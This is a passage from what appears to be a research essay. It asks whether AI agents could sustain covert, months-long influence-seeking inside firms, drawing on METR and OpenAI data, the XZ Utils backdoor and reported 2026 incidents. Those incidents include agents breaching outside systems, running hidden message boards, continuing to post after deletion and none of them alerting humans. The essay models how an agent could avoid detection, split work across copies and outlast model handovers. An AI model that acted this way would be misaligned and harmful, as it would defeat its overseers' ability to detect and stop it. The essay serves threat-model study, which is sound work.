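Nobody has cleanly separated the gains that come from better models from those that come from better scaffolds. Vending-Bench 2 introduced better note-taking tools along with its new rules, and the models improved at the same time. Chen and colleagues count separating the two among the field's main open problems. It matters for estimating when slow, covert influence-seeking becomes feasible, because a better model takes months to train, while a better scaffold can be a software update that lengthens the runs of models already in use. If poor notes are what now stops agents from following a plan for months, they could gain that ability suddenly, well before the date extrapolated from a smooth trend in task horizons.

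## Whether benchmark horizons carry over to open-ended work

An agent with perfect notes could follow a plan for months and still be bad at the work the plan requires. Suppose it wants the authority to approve purchases at a firm. It has to find out who really grants that authority, do things that person values, and wait for the next budget round to learn whether any of it helped. METR measures horizons almost entirely on tasks that a program can score, unlike these steps.

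METR never presented the task horizon as a measure of work in general. Its 2025 paper *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, which introduced the idea to a wider audience, acknowledged that the agents of the time could not reliably do even fairly low-skill computer work such as remote executive assistance, and that the link between rising capabilities and real-world impact was unclear.

### What the test tasks leave out

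Kwa and colleagues named five systematic differences between their tasks and real ones, which Witkin quotes:

- A program scores every task, so the tasks are less open-ended and call for fewer value judgements.
- No task involves other autonomous agents, either as partners or as rivals.
- Few tasks make the agent economise on a limited resource.
- Very few tasks punish a single mistake.
- The environment usually stays the same unless the agent changes it.

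A covert effort inside a firm would differ from the test tasks in all five ways. Goodwill is a limited resource, for instance, because a colleague who has done three odd favours may refuse a fourth. The environment also changes by itself when that colleague leaves or a new manager reviews everyone's access.

Lee adds that people often don't know at the start which task needs doing, that goals change along the way, and that colleagues may disagree afterwards about how good the work was. These problems probably get worse as tasks get longer. According to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, METR pointed out in January 2026 that all its tasks are self-contained, while most real month-long projects require collaboration.

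Kwa and colleagues tried to measure the effect of such differences by rating their longer tasks on 16 "messiness" factors, such as whether a single mistake has serious consequences. They found that agents did worse on messier tasks even after allowing for length. No model succeeded on more than 30% of the messier half. Witkin argues that this should have been METR's headline result, since those tasks are closer to what engineers do.

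The 30% figure is dated, because the best model in that study had a horizon of one hour. A more durable finding is that success rose at a similar rate on the messier and cleaner tasks, which suggests that messiness lowers the horizon without slowing its growth. But even METR's messier tasks were fairly tidy. The average messiness score was about 3 out of 16 and no task scored above 8, while Kwa and colleagues thought that writing a good research paper would score between 9 and 15.

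Automatic scoring also misses some unfinished work. In *Algorithmic vs. Holistic Evaluation* (2025), METR tested Claude 3.7 Sonnet on 18 real jobs from two large open-source projects. Its code passed the automatic tests in 38% of attempts, but METR judged none of the passing work it reviewed ready to add to the project, because of problems such as missing tests and poor documentation. Fixing it would have taken a person 26 minutes on average, about a third of the time needed for the whole job. On a software team, somebody else can make those fixes, but an agent hiding its purpose would have to make them alone or reveal the purpose to whoever helped.

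METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) gives a rough comparison of horizons across different kinds of work. The best models of mid-2025 had horizons of roughly one to several hours in programming, competition mathematics and science questions, with doubling times between two and six months. Horizons for using a computer by looking at the screen were 40 to 100 times shorter but grew at a similar rate. Self-driving improved more slowly. Overall, horizon lengths varied far more between domains than growth rates did. However, none of the domains involved winning people over.

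The growth rate may not carry over to that kind of work. Developers have improved models at programming and mathematics through reinforcement learning, in which a model tries many answers and training strengthens whatever led to the correct ones. Newsroom America reports that this is harder when success is ill-defined or slow to confirm. If a task involves earning trust over a year, for example, the feedback needed for training arrives very slowly. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found a speed-up in three measures, all concentrated in programming and mathematics, and cautions that progress may not have sped up as much on tasks whose answers are harder to check.

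The same doubt applies to the strongest recent claim of acceleration. After eleven weeks inside Anthropic, METR estimated that the company was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as it had from March 2024 to October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports METR's caveat that the underlying index covers easily verified tasks and might exaggerate the real gain. Outsiders can't check much of this, because Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

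### Work that people have to judge

In autumn 2025, two tests of professional work gave very different results for the same generation of models. For GDPval, OpenAI had experienced professionals write tasks from 44 occupations, and expert graders compared the models' work with a human's without knowing which was which. Claude Opus 4.1 came close to matching the humans. A month later, Scale AI and the Center for AI Safety tested agents on freelance projects in fields such as product design, game development and data analysis. A panel of 40 judges decided whether a reasonable client would accept the work. The best agent, Manus, produced acceptable work on 2.5% of its projects, and Gemini 2.5 Pro did so on 0.8% (Jones, 2025, *AI still fails at completing real-life work tasks, study finds*).

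Part of the difference probably comes from how complete the briefs are. Transformer's *AI models are getting really good at things you do at work* notes that models did well on GDPval when the prompt contained everything they needed, and less well in many occupations that depend on building connections slowly or inferring what a client wants but hasn't said. Influence-seeking is more like those occupations than like writing a report from a complete set of files.

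Models have since become much better at fully specified tasks. In November 2026 OpenAI launched GPT-6.2 Astra, which it says scored 6.2 points higher than its predecessor on a successor to GDPval. On a test of finding the right figures in real spreadsheets and reports, the model answered 62.5% of questions correctly in all five attempts, according to IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work*. These results, which are OpenAI's own, suggest that agents are becoming more reliable at analysis, but in these tests the agents did not choose the questions themselves.

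In METR's November update, Kinniment and colleagues tested models on some tasks that came without a full brief. In one task, models designed new AI evaluations and METR's researchers rated them. According to Newsroom America, which relays an account in *MIT Technology Review*, the researchers considered none of the designs useful. In another task, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people. Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist, was not surprised by the result. He welcomed the new tasks but said a fuller understanding needs much more work.

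A score of zero is an imprecise estimate of the true success rate. If the models had produced ten designs, a true success rate of 25% would still have yielded no useful ones about 6% of the time. With a hundred designs, a true rate of 3% would yield none about 5% of the time. The task also can't show how quickly judgment is improving until some model passes it. Epoch AI ran a similar test of leading models on its own staff's work, and none met its standard. Both organisations employ specialists, and an agent that fails to meet their standards could still be good enough to win over an ordinary office manager.

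METR's work on cost shows a different limit. Its researchers asked six models to speed up the training of a small language model, an open problem on which volunteers had already achieved a speedup of more than 20 times. Each run could spend up to $10,000. METR then worked out the break-even budget, below which an agent achieves the same improvement for less money than a person. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* gives break-even budgets between $0 and $3,300. The best two models, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, sped up training by about 1% and 1.5%.

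METR assumed a human rate of $150 an hour, so $3,300 corresponds to about 22 hours of a person's work. The agents' returns fell behind at that point, but the agents didn't fail, so 22 hours isn't a time horizon. Still, the result suggests that an agent may keep working competently for weeks while running out of good ideas, even in a project like this one, where success was easy to measure with a clock.

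### Inside OpenAI

The best evidence on real work comes from companies that record what their own agents do. OpenAI estimates that from March to October 2026, its agents' success rate rose from 23% to 46% on research tasks that take a human two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on those that take four to eight hours.

The type of work mattered at least as much as its length. Agents succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring training runs, 35% at launching them, and 25% at writing code for the systems that serve models to users. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* gives success rates for broader categories from August to October: 69% for communication, 58% for analysis, and 43% for building research infrastructure. Communication here mainly means telling others what an experiment found, so the 69% is little evidence of skill at bargaining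 or winning trust.

OpenAI also found that agents struggle with research judgment and planning experiments, and that work that looks finished can contain mistakes that take a person considerable effort to correct. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI*, agents rarely did high-level planning, even as their use grew across the other stages of research. So OpenAI's success rates measure how often agents can carry out parts of a plan that people made, while an agent seeking influence covertly would also have to make the plan.

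### Naam's case that real horizons are far shorter

Naam, in *The Real World vs the Graphs*, argues that company data of this kind prove the well-known task-horizon charts are badly misleading. He calculates that agents succeed 80% of the time on tasks of about nine minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI. The OpenAI figure already includes an upward adjustment for ambiguous or impossible requests and faulty tools. He compares these figures with 80% horizons predicted from general capability scores, using the relationship between scores and horizons among models METR had tested. The predicted horizons are 41 times as long as the Google figure and 33 times as long as the OpenAI figure. He adds that the gap is widening, because OpenAI's 80% horizon grew much more slowly from June to October than the charts imply.

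His claim about length is hard to dismiss, but some of the gap comes from how the comparison is made. The benchmark figure is an estimate of roughly six to nine hours. Claude Mythos Preview's 80% horizon on METR's chart is four hours, which is only 15 times his OpenAI figure and 27 times his Google figure. METR also measures task length by how long newcomers take, while the companies' task lengths may be closer to the time their own researchers need. But even the tenfold difference that Naam allows for this would leave a gap of about three times for OpenAI and four times for Google.

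This correction doesn't make the agents any more capable, though, and a covert effort inside a company is naturally measured in experienced employees' hours. A starting point 33 times lower takes about five doublings to make up, or a year and a half at the November rate.

Requests that no agent could complete can greatly shorten an 80% horizon. If 15% of the jobs that researchers hand over are too vague or broken to finish, an agent has to succeed on 94% of the others to reach 80% overall. On METR's curve with a β of 0.8, the task length at which an agent succeeds 94% of the time is nearly six times shorter than the length at which it succeeds 80% of the time. Naam adjusts for such jobs and reports that the uncertainty changes none of his overall conclusions much, but the effect is so large that the 16-minute figure depends heavily on the accuracy of the adjustment.

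His claim about growth is more doubtful, and OpenAI's numbers allow a rough test of it. The results below come from placing the two groups of tasks at their geometric midpoints (about 2.8 and 5.7 hours) and running METR's curve through them.

| | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Success on tasks of 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| Success on tasks of 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |
| Steepness of the curve (β) | 1.0 | 0.66 |
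| Implied 50% horizon | 51 minutes | 2 hours 13 minutes |
| Implied 80% horizon | 13 minutes | 16 minutes |

On this calculation, the 50% horizon grew by a factor of 2.6 in seven months, doubling every five months. METR's November rate would have given a factor of nearly four, so the horizon grew more slowly on real work than on the benchmark, though still quickly. The 80% horizon grew by only about 30%, which would mean a doubling time of a year and a half. Naam could be right that the 80% horizon has barely moved even though agents have improved quickly on tasks that take hours.

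Each of these curves is drawn through only two points, so the calculation can't reveal a bad fit. The 80% values are also far shorter than the shortest tasks used, and their agreement with Naam's 16 minutes is partly luck, since he adjusted his figure upwards and the table's values are unadjusted. The 50% horizon for October is much more reliable because it is close to the length of the tasks OpenAI measured.

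Lewis (2026) argues in *General capability* that such disagreements are hard to settle because no measure of AI capability has units that always represent the same amount of improvement. We need such units to say whether progress is speeding up or slowing down, just as we need each degree Celsius to represent the same amount of warming. How much the gap between benchmarks and work is widening depends on whether we use the 50% or the 80% horizon. The 80% horizon is more relevant to a covert effort that one mistake could end, but it is also less certain here.

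#### When people change what they delegate

METR gives every model the same tasks, but OpenAI's researchers choose which tasks to give their agents, and their choices change over time. This could distort the measured growth rate in either direction. If researchers learn which jobs agents do well and stop delegating the rest, the success rate rises even if the agents haven't improved. If they give better agents harder jobs, the success rate understates the improvement.

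A shift toward easier jobs can't easily explain the rise from 23% to 46%. The success rate was 79% for monitoring training runs and 25% for writing serving code. Suppose, for simplicity, that these rates applied to tasks of every length and never changed. Monitoring would then have to grow from none of the delegated work to almost two fifths of it for the average to reach 46%. But Help Net Security reports that between January and August, OpenAI's researchers gave agents more complex and longer-running tasks, while measured success generally increased across several levels of difficulty, so the changing mix probably hid some of the progress.

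Harder requests could also explain why the implied curve became flatter. If researchers used to do every delicate 15-minute fix themselves and now delegate some, the failure rate on short tasks stays high even as the agents improve. That would hold down the 80% horizon in particular. A company could test this by keeping a sample of old requests and giving them to each new model.

Naam's evidence is enough to reject reading METR's horizon as a measure of work in general. It is weaker evidence that real-work horizons are growing slowly, because it covers four months, the mix of tasks was changing, and success on the longer tasks more than doubled in the seven months to October.

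### From persuading someone once to a campaign

Influence-seeking also includes persuading people, which none of these records covers. Models look much stronger at that. *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (Hackenburg and colleagues, 2026) reports experiments by researchers at the UK AI Security Institute and Oxford in which AI systems changed people's minds more than champion debaters did. The systems were also nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real donations. The donations are stronger evidence of persuasion, because people can agree with an argument to be polite but rarely give money away for that reason.

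Hackenburg and colleagues' result shows that models are no longer poor at persuasion, at least in single conversations. Poor persuasion is therefore no longer a strong reason to think slow influence-seeking is a long way off. But the result is only weak evidence about a campaign of several months, which needs abilities that one conversation doesn't test.

The most obvious requirement is keeping a story consistent, because colleagues, unlike donors, come back with questions and compare what they heard. A very persuasive agent might even get into trouble faster, by making promises and giving explanations that it later has to stand by.

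When an agent works with the same people for a long time, they also have time to persuade it, as reporters did with the vending-machine agent at the *Wall Street Journal*. Agreements also have to last. GPT-5.6 Sol may have profited from undercutting its own price agreement in the simulated vending contest, but an agent that did this in a firm where the same people meet every week would have trouble getting a second agreement.

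In an experiment, researchers decide whom the model talks to and what it should argue for. An agent seeking influence would have to choose its own targets and timing. For example, it might have to work out that a particular manager controls a budget, that the right time to act is after the audit, and that a direct request would look strange. This is more like the high-level planning that agents rarely do at OpenAI than like a debate.

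Ethan Mollick's experiment in *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, published in One Useful Thing, shows how uneven these abilities can be. He told Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 to launch a business that would earn him at least $20,000 a year and take no more than 20 minutes of his time each month. The model screened 22 ideas and chose a newsletter telling equipment salespeople which park and water projects local governments were planning. It read public agendas from 201 city and county governments for the first issues, and wrote a marketing plan and a price list. Turning a vague goal into a concrete plan goes well beyond what METR's original tasks required. But a plan and some sample issues don't show that the model could find customers and keep them for a year, and the definition of general intelligence Mollick uses to judge it explicitly excludes dealing with other people.

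Andon Labs' San Francisco shop, where an agent manages employees under its founders' supervision, is closer to the right kind of test. A better test would have an agent work with the same ten people for three months and leave them free to discuss the agent with each other. At the end, researchers would measure how much authority the people had given it and how many still trusted it. They could give the agent a harmless secret goal and get everyone's consent to being misled about something.

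An agent might not need much persuasion at first, though. In Christiano's account, systems gain influence early on mostly by being useful. When OpenAI asked its researchers what they would give up to keep the best coding agents for three months, the median answer was 30% of their team's computing power or, in a separate question, 40% of its staff. Those agents still fail at more than half of the tasks that take a person two to four hours. People evidently depend on agents long before the agents can be left alone with a project, and that dependence gives agents access without any deliberate effort to gain it. An agent with a hidden aim would need harder skills, such as persuasion, only once it wanted something its ordinary work didn't already give it.

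## Whether a year-long effort needs a year-long horizon

Gaining access through ordinary useful work can take a long time. One of the best-documented efforts of this kind, run by people as far as anyone knows, lasted more than two years but probably took far less than two years of work. This suggests that, contrary to the fifth premise, an agent doesn't need a two-year horizon for a two-year effort.

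### The XZ Utils case

XZ Utils is free software for compressing files, and many Linux systems depend on it. In 2021 its only maintainer was Lasse Collin, an unpaid volunteer who decided which changes to accept and published new versions. *Timeline of the xz open source attack* (2024) reconstructs what happened next. On 29 October 2021, someone using the name Jia Tan sent a small, harmless change to the project's mailing list. Jia Tan then sent more changes, and Collin began accepting them. Between April and June 2022, people using two other names, probably invented for the purpose, complained that Collin was too slow and urged him to hand the project over. He replied that it was an unpaid hobby, and by the end of June he was calling Jia Tan practically a co-maintainer. By 30 December, Jia Tan could change the code directly.

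For the next 14 months the account did mostly ordinary upkeep, apart from a few changes that look like preparation in hindsight. On 23 February 2024, it added a backdoor, hidden code that would have let the attackers run commands on affected computers without logging in. Five weeks later, Andres Freund, a Microsoft developer who worked on different software, found it. In *backdoor in upstream xz/liblzma leading to ssh server compromise* (Freund, 2024), he writes that he had noticed odd symptoms for some weeks, including remote logins that used too much processing power. The Intercept (2024) describes the discovery as inadvertent. The backdoor had reached only test versions of Linux systems, and *Wolves in the Repository* (Przymus and Durieux, 2025) reports no known case of its use.

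The effort lasted 29 months, which would be about 4,800 hours of full-time work. Defected's *The XZ Utils backdoor*, a worked example for a tool that looks for suspicious contributors, counts 449 commits (saved changes to the code) by Jia Tan, or fewer than four a week. If each commit took two hours, they would have taken about 900 hours in total. Writing the backdoor, reviewing other people's code and answering emails would add to this, perhaps a great deal, but the total could easily be less than half of the 4,800 hours.

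The account's activity also suggests a modest workload. Przymus and Durieux found that most of its changes were to documentation and translations, and only eight commits were malicious. They suspect that it used automatic translation or copied text from other projects, because it covered so many languages. Bachmeyer (2024), in *Analysis on who is Jia Tan, and who he could work for*, found that about 85% of the commits fell within the same five hours of the day. That is weak evidence of part-time work, because a commit's timestamp shows when someone saved a change, not how long the change took. Bachmeyer imagined an office where people spent mornings in planning meetings, and called his analysis a work in progress.

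The attackers spent much of the calendar time waiting. They needed Collin to reply and to trust them, and they timed the backdoor to fit the release schedules of two major Linux distributions. Working more hours would not have earned Collin's trust proportionally faster.

The last five weeks, by contrast, required someone who understood the whole design. On 4 March, a testing tool began reporting errors caused by the backdoor. Within five days the account had published a repaired version, along with a false explanation for the errors. Meanwhile, the developers of another Linux component were removing the link that the backdoor relied on. Responding to these problems and writing the backdoor were the parts of the effort most like the debugging that METR treats as a model long task. Nobody outside the operation knows how many hours they took. But the horizon an agent would need depends on the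 longest piece of work that it can't divide. Here that was probably weeks or months of skilled labour, in an effort that lasted more than two years.

### Dividing the work

The trust-building was easy to divide because most of the jobs were small and the record connecting them was largely public. An agent that took over the account in 2023 could have read the mailing list and the code's history to learn what Jia Tan had said and done. It would have needed private notes only for the plan and the other false names. Przymus and Durieux expect language models to make it easier to build credibility this way.

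Several copies of an agent could also share the work, with one writing code while others play the impatient users. About 700 of OpenAI's agents coordinated when they broke into Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models, in July 2026, according to a METR report from August. The people behind Jia Tan may have divided their work too. The security firm Kaspersky notes on its research site, Securelist, that the malicious commits came at unusual hours for the account. It suggests that a second party may have inserted them or that a team ran the account, but one person in a hurry could have produced the same pattern.

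Other work is much harder to hand over. In June 2023, a contributor named Hans Jansen proposed a change that made the project slightly faster and that the backdoor later depended on. If this was part of the plan, whoever finished the backdoor in 2024 had to know why the change was there and make sure nobody removed it. Similarly, a new agent taking over the persuasion would need to know which arguments Collin had already rejected, and perhaps how annoyed he had seemed. It would depend on earlier agents' notes for all of this and inherit any errors in them.

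Dividing the work among several agents can also make failure more likely. If the hazard falls during a task, each new agent starts again at the high initial hazard. The table compares one agent doing 160 hours of work with ten agents doing 16 hours each. Every agent has a 40-hour horizon, and the plan fails if any part fails. In the table, k is the Weibull shape parameter, which describes how the hazard changes within a single task.

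| Hazard during the task | One agent, 160 hours | Ten fresh agents, 16 hours each |
|---|---|---|
| Falling (k = 0.7) | 16% | 2.6% |
| Constant (k = 1) | 6% | 6% |
| Rising (k = 1.5) | 0.4% | 17% |

Division hurts only if the hazard falls within a task, and Zhao's tentative evidence suggests that it rises.

The comparison also leaves out the main advantage of division, that agents can repeat a failed part without repeating the rest. Even with a falling hazard, each 16-hour part succeeds 69% of the time. If agents notice and retry failed parts, the ten parts take about 14 attempts, or 230 hours of work. An agent that attempts the whole project at once, and learns only at the end whether it worked, needs about six attempts, or 1,000 hours. Division therefore takes less work whenever agents can recognise a failed part and safely repeat it, which they often can't do in covert work.

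### Fifty week-long parts

Suppose a working year of 2,000 hours divides into 50 week-long parts, which an agent must complete in order. Each attempt at a part has a 50% chance of success, roughly the rate Faisal reports for the best models on METR's tasks. If the agent gets only one attempt per part, its chance of completing all 50 is 0.5^50, or about one in 10^15.

If the agent can retry failed parts without penalty, its chance of finishing rises from almost zero to almost 100%, with no increase in its task horizon. It needs two attempts per part on average, or about 100 in total. Even with a limit of ten attempts per part, it would finish 95% of the time.

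In a covert effort, some failures would end everything, for example because a colleague reports a strange request. Let q be the share of failed attempts that do this. Each attempt then succeeds with probability 1/2, ends the effort with probability q/2, and otherwise leaves the agent free to try again. Harmless failures put the agent back where it was, so only the other two outcomes matter, and the chance of eventually completing a part is

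(1/2) / (1/2 + q/2) = 1/(1 + q)

The table gives the chance of completing all 50 parts, which is (1 + q)^(−50) if each attempt has a 50% success rate. For a success rate of p, q(1 − p)/p replaces q.

| Share of failures that end the effort | 50% success per attempt | 75% success per attempt | 90% success per attempt |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | almost certain | almost certain | almost certain |
| 1% | 61% | 85% | 95% |
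| 2% | 37% | 72% | 89% |
| 5% | 9% | 44% | 76% |
| 10% | 0.9% | 19% | 58% |
| All | 1 in 10^15 | 1 in 1.8 million | 0.5% |

An agent that succeeds on half its attempts and can keep trying will fail about 50 times over the course of the effort. If 2% of failures were serious enough to end the effort, those 50 would include one such failure on average, so even a small share of them makes the effort much less likely to succeed.

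A longer horizon helps by making failures rarer. On METR's curve with a β of 0.8, an agent that succeeds at 75% of week-long tasks has a 50% horizon of about 160 hours, and one that succeeds at 90% has a horizon of about 620 hours. If a tenth of failures are fatal, going from a 40-hour horizon to a 160-hour one raises the chance of finishing the year from 0.9% to 19%. Making each failure a third as likely to be fatal would have the same effect. An agent could therefore become capable of a long covert effort by getting more cautious, and its measured horizon might not show the change.

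The XZ attackers survived several mistakes. Defected found that the account's commits switched between time zones 14 times, and that two of the switches would have required impossibly fast travel. Anyone could have seen this in the public record, but the attack continued until heavy processor use during logins gave it away. A mistake probably had a low chance of ending the attack while the account was building trust, and a much higher chance once the backdoor was in place.

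#### Where the example is too optimistic

Retries don't help with tasks that an agent always fails. METR's GPT-5 agent always failed about a third of the tasks near its horizon. If each of the 50 parts independently had a one-in-three chance of being impossible for the agent, the chance that it could do all 50 would be about 1 in 600 million.

The agent would then have to find other ways to reach the same goal. If there were five ways to do each part, and each way had an independent one-in-three chance of being impossible, there would be an 81% chance that every part had at least one workable way. Attackers do have alternatives. LWN's *Free software's not-so-eXZellent adventure* argues that if the route through XZ had been closed, the attacker would have chosen another. But more alternatives don't help if one weakness, such as poor judgment about people, makes an agent fail at all of them.

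A 50% success rate on week-long parts is also optimistic for real work. A working year contains about 350 research tasks of four to eight hours, and at the 35% success rate that OpenAI gives for October, an agent would fail about 650 times before completing them all. It would have a 37% chance of finishing if only about one failure in 650 were fatal, compared with one in 50 in the original example.

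The agent also has to know when it has failed. A manager who has become suspicious may say nothing, and the agent would then go on to the next part as though the last one had succeeded.

### Handing over to a new model

An AI effort lasting two years would also have to outlast the model that started it. OpenAI released GPT-5.5 in April 2026 and planned to remove it from ChatGPT that October. GPT-6 Astra came out in September, and OpenAI had released version 6.2 by Thanksgiving, according to the blogger thezvi in *AI #196*. If a new model took over every six months, an effort as long as the XZ attack would involve five models and four handovers. The aim would survive all four handovers 41% of the time if each successor had an 80% chance of adopting it, and 6% of the time if each had a 50% chance.

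A human organisation can recruit people who share its purpose or pay people to work toward it. An agent with a hidden aim usually can't influence which model replaces it. The new model might share the aim because its developers trained it similarly. It might also find the plan in its predecessor's notes and follow it as if it were part of the job. But it might ignore the plan or show it to the user.

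The old model may also remain in use. A company can remove a model from its chat product and still offer it to business customers. If a model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) are public, nobody can recall every copy. An agent that controlled its own computing resources could keep running the old model, though it would miss the improvements in newer ones.

Those improvements could be large. Suppose the agent spreads the 50 parts evenly over a year, always uses the newest model, and starts with a 40-hour horizon that doubles every 3.6 months. If β is 0.8 and a tenth of failures are fatal, its chance of finishing rises from 0.9% to about 11%. Changing models makes the later parts easier, but a successor may not adopt the aim, and the overall effect depends mostly on how often successors do.

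Developers could measure this by training a model to pursue a harmless secret aim, letting it work and keep notes for a few weeks, and then handing the job to a newer model without that training. They would count how often the new model continued the plan, ignored it or reported it. They could then repeat the test with a successor trained the same way as the first model to see how much the notes matter.

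### Influence without a plan

The selection process that Christiano describes doesn't require agents to pass on an aim when they hand over work. Suppose a few of a firm's agents habitually ask for more access than their tasks require. Those agents get stuck less often, so managers keep them and copy their settings.

How fast this happens depends on how often firms choose between agents and how much the habit helps. If 1% of agents start with the habit, and each round of choosing multiplies the odds that an agent has it by 1.2, half of them will have it after about 25 rounds. That takes about six years if the firm chooses every quarter and about two years if it chooses every month. If each round multiplies the odds by 1.5, it takes 11 or 12 rounds. The calculation doesn't depend on the doubling time of task horizons, although longer horizons might lead firms to use more agents and give them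 more access.

Selection can build up only behavior that is rewarded along the way. It could have favored Jia Tan's useful contributions, since each made the account a little more trusted, but not the backdoor, which was worth nothing to the attackers until other people had installed it. Selection could therefore put many AI systems in positions like Jia Tan's without producing a plan like the attackers' to exploit them. This is still a problem if people can't revoke the systems' access, or if a later system does have such a plan.

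The habit also has to survive when firms change models. It could persist through the instructions and permission lists that firms carry over, or through training methods that reward it again in each new model. If every new model started without the habit and with fresh permissions, selection would have to start again each time.

People's reliance on agents is growing fast. OpenAI reports that its median researcher used $2,400 worth of agent computing a day in October 2026, at list prices, up 62% from September. At the 90th percentile, the figure was $23,000, more than double September's. But we would expect the same growth if the agents were simply useful, so it isn't evidence that firms are selecting for influence-seeking.

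Comparing agents that do their assigned work equally well would give better evidence. If firms more often kept and expanded the ones that had gathered access they didn't need, selection would be favouring influence itself. Researchers could also give successive versions of the same product an identical task that offers unnecessary permissions, and record how often each version took them. If later versions took them more often despite developers' efforts to train the habit out, that would suggest selection was outweighing the training. Firms could also withdraw the unneeded permissions and record how often they had to restore them because other work had come to depend on them.

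## How long an effort could stay undetected

People can discover a covert effort even if the agent behind it makes no mistakes. A new manager may review old permissions, or an engineer may look into slow logins, as Freund did when he found the XZ backdoor. Horizon tests don't measure this risk, because the agent's score depends on finishing the task, not on whether anyone would have noticed something odd over the following year.

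The detection rate d is the chance per month that someone notices the effort and stops it. The example of 50 week-long parts already counted discoveries that follow directly from a failed attempt, so d covers only the others here. If d stays constant, the chance of lasting M months is

(1 − d)^M

| Detection rate per month | Lasts 6 months | Lasts 12 months | Lasts 24 months | Ten linked copies all last 24 months |
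|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 94% | 89% | 79% | 9% |
| 5% | 74% | 54% | 29% | 1 in 220,000 |
| 10% | 53% | 28% | 8% | 1 in 96 billion |

This is a constant hazard like Ord's, but it applies to calendar time, so someone could discover the agent even while it is only waiting. To have an even chance of lasting 24 months, the agent needs d to be below 2.8%, and for an 80% chance it needs d to be below 0.9%.

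The chance that an agent finishes the work undetected is its chance of finishing multiplied by its chance of staying hidden. In the 50-part example, an agent that succeeded on half its attempts, with 2% of failures fatal, finished the year's work 37% of the time. If the work is spread over 12 months, a 5% chance of detection each month lowers the chance of finishing undetected to 20%, and a 10% chance each month lowers it to 10%.

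### Why linked copies may not fail independently

The last column of the table assumes that each of ten copies has the same monthly risk of detection, d, and that finding one exposes the rest, perhaps because they share an account or mention each other in their notes. The probability that all ten stay hidden for 24 months is then (1 − d)^240.

This treats the ten risks as independent, which is a strong assumption. Copies of one model inside one company behave similarly and work under the same monitoring, so whatever hides one probably hides the others. If people would always detect either all ten copies or none, ten would be no more likely to be detected than one, and at a 1% detection rate their chance of staying undetected for 24 months would be 79% instead of 9%. If half of each copy's 1% risk came from causes common to all ten, the chance would be 27%.

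People who conspire also risk one of them talking. About 1,200 OpenAI agents used an unauthorised message board in July 2026, and US congressman Casar pointed out in a letter to the company that none of them alerted a human. Some agents did refuse to join in. If each agent had a 1% chance of alerting someone, independently of the others, the chance of none doing so would have been about 1 in 170,000. Either the chance for each agent was far below 1%, or agents running on the same model tend to make the same choice. They may also have had no obvious way to reach anyone.

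The risk of detection may also differ between workplaces. Suppose half of all covert efforts take place where d is 1% and half where it is 20%. Using the average of 10.5% for every effort would give a 7% chance of lasting 24 months, but 40% would actually last that long, nearly all of them in the lax workplaces. An average detection rate can therefore make long efforts look much rarer than they would be, especially if agents can tell which workplaces are lax.

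### The incidents of 2026

AI companies and outside researchers disclosed incidents in 2026 that give some evidence of how long unauthorised activity can continue. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) has the most detailed timeline. On 12 May, during a training run, an agent left a note in an internal store of software packages, asking other agents for a missing file. OpenAI had meant to keep the agents apart, but they turned the store into a message board and used it to share ways of reaching the internet. In July, agents taking a cybersecurity test broke into Hugging Face. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) counted more than 70,000 messages and files on the main board between 8 and 13 July.

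Another OpenAI agent, assigned to research medical spending, broke into a statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) gives a timeline based on documents tabled in parliament. OpenAI's security team had recorded the breach by 12 August, after a retrospective review of billions of runs. On 10 September it emailed the responsible agency's address for tips from the public, and the agency's staff saw the message the next day. *Albanese calls OpenAI agent’s Medicare breach ‘unacceptable’* (Jose and Thomas, 2026) reports that the government's own systems had failed to detect the breach.

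OpenAI's agents also took over DseWiki, a dormant German programming wiki, to exchange answers to timed tests. They first tried to edit a group of German wikis on 11 May and succeeded on 24 May, as tbreak (2026) reports. The activity lasted about six weeks, and outside researchers uncovered it in late August, according to TechSpot.

Other companies have had similar incidents. Anthropic disclosed on 30 July that its models had broken into three real organisations during misconfigured tests going back to April, according to Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026). Jose and Thomas report that Google and Meta have also disclosed that their agents accessed outside systems.

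| Incident | Start | Length | Discovery | Public disclosure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI agents' message boards and the Hugging Face breach | 12 May (first message); 11 July (breach) | nearly ten weeks, with a break in July; the breach took three days | partly seen in late May; alert on 19 July | 16 July by Hugging Face; 21 July by OpenAI |
| OpenAI agents on DseWiki | 24 May | about six weeks | late August, by outside researchers | 4 September |
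| OpenAI agent in the Medicare portal | 19 June | one early morning | by 12 August, in OpenAI's review | 24 September |
| Anthropic's test breaches | April | – | – | 30 July |

In several of these cases people noticed something long before they stopped it. An OpenAI team saw message-board activity and forbidden internet access in late May, but the leaders who handled a security incident in early July didn't know the board existed. According to Casar, OpenAI's systems flagged suspicious activity on 27 June and 5 July, and the company let its evaluations continue both times. When OpenAI rebuilt the package store, it wiped the board without realising what it was, and by 8 July the agents had set up another. On the German wiki, the agents kept posting after the administrator began deleting their pages, according to eSecurity Planet's *OpenAI Confirms AI Agents Used German Wiki to Bypass Restrictions*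 (2026).

In the model, d includes only discoveries that end the effort. If people have a 10% chance of noticing an effort each month but act effectively on only half of what they notice, d is 5%, and the chance of lasting 24 months is 29% rather than 8%. People who notice an effort may also be unable to tell whose agent is responsible. *OpenAI says its models engaged with US government websites* (Huamani and Burke, 2026) reports that the research lab Transluce found unauthorised activity on several US government websites and could not clearly attribute some of that activity to OpenAI.

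#### Why the delays don't give a detection rate

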